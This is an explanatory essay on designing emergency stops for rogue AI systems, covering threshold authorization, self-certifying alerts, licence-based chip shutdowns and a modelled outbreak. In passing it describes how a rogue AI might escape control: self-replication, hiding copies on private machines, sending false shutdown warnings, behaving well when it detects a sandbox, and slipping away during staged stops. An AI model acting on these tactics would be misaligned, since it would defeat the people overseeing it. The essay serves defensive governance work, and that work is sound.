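Neither company had ordered a stop, and whoever ordered a deliberate shutdown could at least warn customers and save their data first. But the shutdown would still affect many of the same people. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that losing a model could disrupt a business's work overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks smaller companies are at greater risk because they are more likely to depend on the same few models.

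An outage as long as Amazon's would stop every chip with a one-hour license, but chips with a one-day license would keep running if they had renewed it recently and still had power.

### When a stop disarms the defenders

A shutdown aimed at a rogue AI can also switch off the tools people are using to fight it. According to Perez, Hugging Face's own agents helped its security team stop the July attack. The company then used AI to analyze the attack. The June order against Anthropic took Mythos 5 away from everyone, including cyber-defenders.

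How much defenders lose depends on where the stop takes place.

| What the holder stops | What defenders lose | What they could still use |
|---|---|---|
| One company's models | Tools that rely on those models | Another company's models |
| All commercial models | Most AI tools | An openly released model |
| The largest clouds | Rented servers, and any records or messages stored there | An openly released model on their own chips |
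| Every AI chip that needs a license | AI tools on all of those chips | Older chips, conventional software and people |

A rogue AI might lose less than the defenders, because any copies it had on older or privately owned machines would keep running while the defenders waited for new licenses.

Losing their own tools can cancel the benefit of a stop for defenders. If copies double every six hours and spread at random, a stop with 65 percent coverage gives defenders 25 hours instead of nine to remove the average copy, or 2.9 times as long. If losing their tools slows them by more than a factor of 2.9, they are worse off against the surviving copies than without the stop. At 95 percent coverage, they have 20 times as long.

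Even a smaller slowdown can matter. A team that needs 20 hours with AI tools would miss the nine-hour limit without the stop, but the stop would give it enough time. If the stop also took away those tools and the work then took 40 hours, the team would still be too late. Hugging Face estimated that AI cut its analysis from days to hours, so a slowdown of this size is plausible. If the rogue AI avoids the machines the stop covers, the limit stays at nine hours, and any slowdown makes the team less likely to meet it.

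### Fallbacks, stages and drills

Defenders can prepare systems that do not depend on anything the holder might stop. Guccione recommends listing which business processes use which models and preparing a fallback for the most important ones. Barlet recommends avoiding dependence on any single provider. A second provider helps only if the switch does not stop it too, and a government switch might stop both. Renting replacements during the crisis may also fail. During Amazon's October 2025 outage, customers in the affected region could not start new servers for much of the day.

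Perez argues that failures in systems this complex are normal, and that the law should prepare for the stop itself to fail. The safest fallback is a method that uses no AI, such as printed instructions, conventional filters or staff who can run a power station by hand. But these methods are slower, and people lose skills they rarely use. These methods also can't do work that was never practical without AI, such as reading tens of thousands of log entries in an afternoon.

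A holder could instead exempt defenders' machines from the stop. Those machines would then be the best place for a rogue AI to hide, and it might need only one stolen password to get in. The exemption would have to be narrow, and someone would have to watch the exempted machines closely while every other system was off.

Stopping machines in stages limits the damage from a mistake. After its accident, CrowdStrike began releasing this kind of update to a few machines first. If it had sent the faulty update to 1 percent of the machines first and noticed the crashes, it would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. A holder could stop 1 percent of the target machines, wait ten minutes, stop another 10 percent, wait ten more minutes and then stop the rest. If the rogue AI's copies doubled every six hours, their number would grow by only about 4 percent in those 20 minutes.

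But the early stages also warn the AI, which could use the 20 minutes to move copies of itself out of reach. And a short wait reveals only immediate problems. A hospital whose backup system lasts four hours would look fine after ten minutes.

Drills can find switches that do not work and dependencies that nobody has recorded. ITPro cites a survey by Kiteworks in which 79 percent of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organizations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so it benefits from alarming results, but even a much lower figure would be worrying.

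Operating licenses would need their own drills. Licenses would be renewed every day, but refusal would go untested unless the authorizer sometimes withheld them on purpose. The authorizer could start with a few chips in a data center that had agreed to take part.

A scheduled drill is still easier than an attack. The staff are awake, the telephones work and nobody is trying to disable the switch. Organizers can make the drill harder by cutting off the usual communications or hiring people to attack the switch, but they can't reproduce an opponent more capable than the attackers they hire. A full rehearsal would also cause some of the damage it was meant to prevent, so most operators will test one part at a time. The problem at Amazon came from how two copies of a program interacted, and testing either copy alone would probably have missed it.

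## Sharing the authority without losing the speed

If several holders shared the power to stop AI systems, a single theft, mistake or abuse would no longer be enough to misuse it. The usual objection is that sharing takes time, but the delay depends on how they share the power. Operators who each act alone on their own machines don't have to wait for anyone, while a group that holds the power jointly has to wait until enough members agree.

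### Warnings that a machine can check for itself

Hugging Face did not need anyone's permission to cut off the agents in July. But an operator that has not yet noticed an attack depends on a warning from someone else, and needs a reason to believe it. A rogue AI could send false warnings to trick thousands of operators into shutting down harmless systems.

Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues (2005), in *Vigilante*, solved this problem for computer worms. In their prototype, machines warn each other with self-certifying alerts, which are messages that contain their own proof:

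1. A few machines act as detectors. They run a program that worms might attack, such as a database server, and watch for data from the network taking control of it.
2. When that happens, the detector writes an alert. It names the program, lists the messages that took control and marks where in them the attacker's instructions go.
3. A machine that receives the alert replaces those instructions with a harmless signal. It then sends the messages to a copy of the program in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment.
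4. If the signal goes off, the program has the flaw. The machine suspends its real copy of the program, builds a filter that blocks the attack and installs it. It also passes the alert on.

If the signal doesn't go off, the machine ignores the alert, so it never has to trust the sender. A false alert cannot pass the test, but a true one occasionally fails it too, for example when an attack works only if the program happens to do several things in a particular order.

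Costa and colleagues tested the prototype on a chain of five computers, with a detector at one end and a vulnerable machine at the other. They used Slammer, Code Red and Blaster, a worm that attacked Windows.

| Worm | From the attack on the detector to a verified warning at the far end | Building the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 0.08 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Blaster | 0.3 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
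| Code Red | 3.0 seconds | 3.4 seconds |

They also simulated a network of 500,000 machines, of which 75,000 were vulnerable to Slammer. With 75 of those acting as detectors, the worm infected less than 5 percent of the vulnerable machines, even when infected machines flooded the network with fake alerts. The real Slammer infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines. An alert took about 2.5 seconds to reach almost every vulnerable machine in the simulation. The defense worked less well against a worm that doubled every second, about eight times as fast as Slammer.

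Nobody in this system has power over anyone else's machine, yet it reacts far faster than an official could. This contradicts the claim that stopping a fast attack at many sites requires concentrating authority in a few holders. The system still has a central certification authority, which gives each machine its identity so that an attacker can't pose as thousands of machines, but that authority cannot order a stop. The evidence also comes from a small laboratory test and a simulation, not from years of use on the internet.

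### Why nobody can yet prove that an agent is rogue

The claim in a self-certifying alert is that sending a program the specified messages lets you take control of it. Anyone with the program can repeat the test and get a clear answer. But whether an agent is rogue also depends on what people have authorized it to do. An agent scanning a company's network might be an intruder, or it might be running a security test that the company ordered. Its actions could be identical in both cases, so a recording of them would not show which it was.

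Replaying the agent's behavior wouldn't settle it either. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent that stole a password once may not do it again. It may also recognize the sandbox and behave well there. An operator without the model's weights can't run the replay at all.

Some narrower claims are easier to check:

- A developer could digitally sign a statement that it did not authorize a particular job. Cloud firms could check the signature at once, but would have to trust the developer to tell the truth.
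- A developer that had never released a model could publish a fingerprint of its weights, a short code calculated from them. A matching file on someone else's machine would show that the weights had leaked, though not whether a person or an AI had copied them. Changing a single weight would change the fingerprint.
- An operator could plant a fake password that no legitimate program has any reason to use. Any attempt to use it would be strong evidence of an intruder.

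If a rogue AI spread by attacking a software flaw, the alerts could work unchanged, because they would only have to prove the flaw. They would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from logging in with a stolen password in July. In cases like that, each operator has to judge the warning for itself, and some will judge badly or too slowly.

### Three approvals out of five

When evidence is not conclusive on its own, the members of a group can check one another's judgment. Threshold authorization requires at least k of n independent holders of the authority to approve a stop.

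Suppose there are five holders. Each has a 2 percent chance of being compromised, meaning that an attacker can make it approve a wrongful stop, and a 10 percent chance of failing to answer a real alarm in time. A single holder acting alone would have those same error rates. If a stop needs three approvals, an attacker has to control at least three holders. The probability of that is

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.008 percent

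The 10 is the number of ways to choose three holders out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. The group fails to act if at least three holders do not answer, which has a probability of

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9 percent

| Rule | Wrongful stop | Failure to act | When the stop begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 2% | 10% | When that holder answers |
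| Any one of five | 9.6% | 0.001% | At the fastest answer |
| Two of five | 0.4% | 0.05% | At the second-fastest |
| Three of five | 0.008% | 0.9% | At the third-fastest |
| Four of five | 0.00008% | 8% | At the fourth-fastest |
| All five | Almost never | 41% | At the slowest |

Compared with a single holder, the three-of-five rule makes wrongful stops about 260 times rarer and failures to act about 12 times rarer. A compromised holder could also refuse to approve a real stop, which would raise the rule's failure rate to 1.4 percent, compared with about 12 percent for a single holder.

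Sharing the authority adds some delay. If four holders answer after 2, 5, 9 and 30 minutes and the fifth never does, the stop begins after 9 minutes, when the third answers. A single holder might have answered after 2 minutes, but might also never have answered.

The holders can be machines as well as people. Five separate monitoring systems could each send a signed approval within about a second, so threshold authorization can work with automatic stops. Even against an AI that spread as fast as Slammer, one extra second would mean only about 8 percent more copies.

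But these numbers hold only if the holders fail independently. If all five rely on the same detector, anyone who fools it gets all five approvals, so requiring more than one adds no protection against that attack. Even a 0.1 percent chance of an attack that compromises every holder at once would be about 13 times the 0.008 percent.

Political pressure can have the same effect, since five American companies might all receive the same letter from the Commerce Department. The holders should therefore use different detectors and answer to different governments, though this would probably make it harder for them to agree on what counts as an emergency.

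### How quickly groups have acted

Blockchains provide some evidence of how much sharing authority slows an emergency response. A blockchain is a record, usually of payments, that many computers maintain together. Programs that run on blockchains can hold large sums of money, and many have an emergency stop in case thieves find a flaw. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) examines 52 emergency interventions.

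| Who could order the stop | Cases | Typical time to contain the attack | Containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed holders of digital keys | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38% |
| A council with delegated powers | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54% |
| A vote or similar process | 5 | Days to weeks | 88% |

The councils were 30 to 60 minutes slower than the key holders. If copies of a rogue AI doubled every six hours, that delay would allow 6 to 12 percent more copies. A three-day vote would allow about 4,000 times as many. Sharing power with a small council therefore adds little delay, but putting the decision to a vote of everyone would take far too long.

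Elem and Talmon's fastest group includes both cases where one key was enough and cases where several holders had to sign, and they don't report separate times for the two. Their figures therefore don't show that a single key is faster than three of five.

The success rates are weak evidence of which kind of holder is best, because there were only five votes, and most of those recovered money after someone else had already contained the attack. The times also exclude everything before the first credible alert. A blockchain theft is relatively easy to recognize because the transfer appears on a public record. A council might argue for much longer about whether an AI is rogue.

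One case shows how an attack can get around a threshold. In October 2024, thieves stole $50 million from Radiant Capital, a lending service, after compromising the devices that some of its key holders used to approve transactions. Radiant's council paused the service on three blockchains less than two hours after the theft began. It could do so because the thieves had not taken over its power to pause.

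### Shared control of chips and data centers

Several proposals would apply the same idea to compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) suggests requiring several parties' consent to unlock the compute for especially risky training runs, a safeguard also used for nuclear weapons. This could prevent a dangerous model from being trained, but it would not stop copies of one that already existed.

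Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, went further in a January 2025 essay, proposing that large-scale AI hardware should run only if three major international bodies all signed an approval every week. The approvals would cover all such hardware or none, so the bodies could not switch off one country's hardware and spare another's. He saw this as a way to gain a year or two if the world needed more time to prepare for advanced AI.

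Buterin's rule requires three bodies to sign every week for the hardware to keep running, so any one of them could shut it all down by refusing. If each had a 2 percent chance of being compromised, the chance of a wrongful worldwide shutdown would be about 6 percent. If any three of five bodies could renew the approval, an attacker would need to control three of them to block it, and the chance would fall to 0.008 percent. Weekly approvals are also too slow for an emergency, because copies of a rogue AI that double every six hours would double 28 times in a week.

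Sharing the authority would make one-hour chip licenses safer, however, because they would no longer depend on a single authorizer's service. Suppose any three of five authorizers could renew a license, and each was out of service 0.1 percent of the time. If their outages were independent, three or more would be down at once, blocking renewals, only about one hundred-millionth of the time. Chips in a data center that lost its own internet connection would still stop when their licenses expired.

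Shared control of data centers could come much sooner than shared control of chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives preliminary ratings of how ready various controls are. It finds no technological hurdles to monitoring or restricting AI in data centers, but it puts controls on chips and consumer computers in its lowest category, for technology without even working prototypes. If these ratings are right, cloud firms could soon require several outside approvals before shutting down a group of servers, but a rogue AI could still exploit the lack of controls on consumer computers.

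### Wider stops need more approval

The number of approvals should depend on how much damage a wrongful stop would do. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides catastrophic incidents into three classes by how drastic the response must be.

| Class | What the response affects | If the loss of control is accidental | If the AI is working against people |
|---|---|---|---|
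| 0 | At most one data center | Automatic kill switches, isolation, checks by people | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures |
| 1 | Important infrastructure, such as cloud regions or networks | Emergency shutdowns by regulators | Cutting off networks and compute, with other countries' help |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure over a wide area | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic harm to bystanders |

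An accidental loss of control might occur when many AI systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. For such cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and are easy to reset. For an AI that resists control, he recommends increasingly severe steps. Each step requires approval from more senior decision-makers than the last and stays in force until someone has verified that the AI is no longer a threat.

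Class 2 shutdowns could affect billions of people's food, water and medical care, so Gruetzemacher thinks they are generally unsuitable for automatic triggers. He allows an exception, with an extreme threshold, for cases where the loss of control has already left people unable to carry out a stop.

But dividing incidents by cause can slow the response. An AI that copied itself to escape control would count as an adversary, so most measures against it would need deliberate approval, even though it might spread faster than an accident. People may also not know the cause at first. They can usually tell how many machines a stop would affect, which is a better basis for deciding who may order it.

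The periods and approvals below are only an illustration.

| Stop | Who can order it | Expires after | Who can renew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session or machine | The operator's software | 1 hour | The operator's staff |
| All suspected copies on one cloud | The cloud firm's staff | 1 day | Three of five holders |
| All suspected copies on every large cloud | Three of five holders | 1 day | Four of five holders |
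| Whole data centers or networks | The government and four of five holders | 1 day | The government, with a court's approval |

Requiring four of five holders to respond often fails when they must answer an alarm within minutes. This is less of a problem for a renewal, because they have a day to respond.

Elem and Talmon give some support for starting with narrow stops. Interventions against single accounts or features contained attacks at least as well as those that halted a whole service or blockchain, and were slightly faster at the median. But this may be because people chose narrow stops when they already knew which account to freeze.

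An emergency stop should expire, but the power to order one should not expire without anyone noticing. Balancer, a trading service on several blockchains, designed its emergency pause to work only for a limited time after each pool of money opened. When thieves attacked in November 2025, the team could pause the newer pools, but its power to pause some older ones had expired, and the thieves emptied them.

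### Many switches and an emergency authority

Every design so far assumes that someone can carry out the stop. Under Perez's proposal, which he calls plural interruptibility, the law would require whoever controls each of his six sites to maintain a way to stop an agent there and to use it when ordered. The regulator could then order the company that has a switch to use it, without needing its own.

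He argues for an emergency power over cloud firms and other infrastructure because voluntary cooperation is fragile. His example is the Conficker worm, which began spreading in November 2008. Security companies, internet address registries and service providers worked together to contain it. But one participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A cloud firm might similarly refuse to stop a customer that paid it millions of dollars a month.

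Plural interruptibility spreads the ability to stop machines more widely than the authority to order a stop. One agency would still issue the emergency orders, and an attacker or a government could misuse that power. Requiring three of five approvals for the widest orders would reduce that risk. Orders would also take time, but operators could act on their own machines in the meantime, and the agency would need to order only the operators who had not acted.

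If more people can order a stop, an impostor has more people to imitate. Perez wants each site to check who sent a command and whether that sender may order that particular stop. The agent must not be able to decide whether a command is valid or disable the system that enforces it. He also wants everyone needed to carry out a stop to be bound by a plan made before the agent goes into use. Otherwise, a cloud firm's lawyers might be reading the customer's contract for the first time while the agent is copying itself.

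Holders would also gain time if an agent's most harmful actions took longer to become final. Perez suggests holding certain payments before they settle and keeping deleted files recoverable for a while. If a bank held an agent's large payments for an hour, a group that took 45 minutes to agree could still prevent the loss. The delay would have to apply only where it was worth the trouble, since most payments are harmless and some are urgent.

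### The same outbreak under three designs

Suppose an alarm reveals 1,000 copies of a rogue AI, with 800 spread across three clouds and 200 on private machines. Gruetzemacher describes a similar "swarm", whose members are not very capable individually but are hard to eradicate together. Suppose also that the number of copies doubles every six hours. To favor the single holder, assume it can stop the copies on all three clouds after 10 minutes, while three of five holders take 20 minutes to agree. If each cloud firm decides for itself, assume it also takes 20 minutes, because it must check the evidence.

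The error rates are the same as before, and each cloud firm acting alone has the same rates as a single holder. All errors are independent. The private owners haven't acted yet.

| | One holder | Three of five | Each operator alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to stop the copies on the clouds | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Share of copies within reach | 80% | 80% | 100%, once private owners act |
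| Average number of copies left after 20 minutes | 291 | 215 | 291 |
| Copies keep running on at least one cloud | 10% | 0.9% | 27% |
| Copies keep running on all three clouds | 10% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Wrongful stop on at least one cloud | 2% | 0.008% | 6% |
| Wrongful stop on all three clouds | 2% | 0.008% | 0.0008% |

The number of copies grows by only 2 percent in the extra 10 minutes. Despite this delay, the three-of-five rule leaves fewer copies on average, because a single holder fails to answer one time in ten, and all the copies then survive. If the copies doubled every 8.5 seconds, 10 minutes would allow about 70 doublings, and none of the designs would work unless software gave the approvals.

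When the operators act alone, they often leave copies running on one cloud but almost never on all three. They also make more mistakes, but each affects only one firm's customers. The designs also work well together. If each cloud firm acted first and three of five holders could order a stop at any firm that had not acted, copies would keep running on at least one cloud in only about 0.2 percent of cases, and the chance of a wrongful stop on all three would stay below 0.01 percent.

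The copies on private machines matter more than any of this. If the owners do nothing, the 200 copies there become 3,200 within a day, even if every cloud provider has stopped the copies on its own servers. If the owners remove each copy after an average of six hours, only about 59 are left after a day, compared with about 430 if they take twelve. Neither the single holder nor the group of five can reach those machines, so the outcome depends on whether the owners receive a warning they can check and know how to act on.
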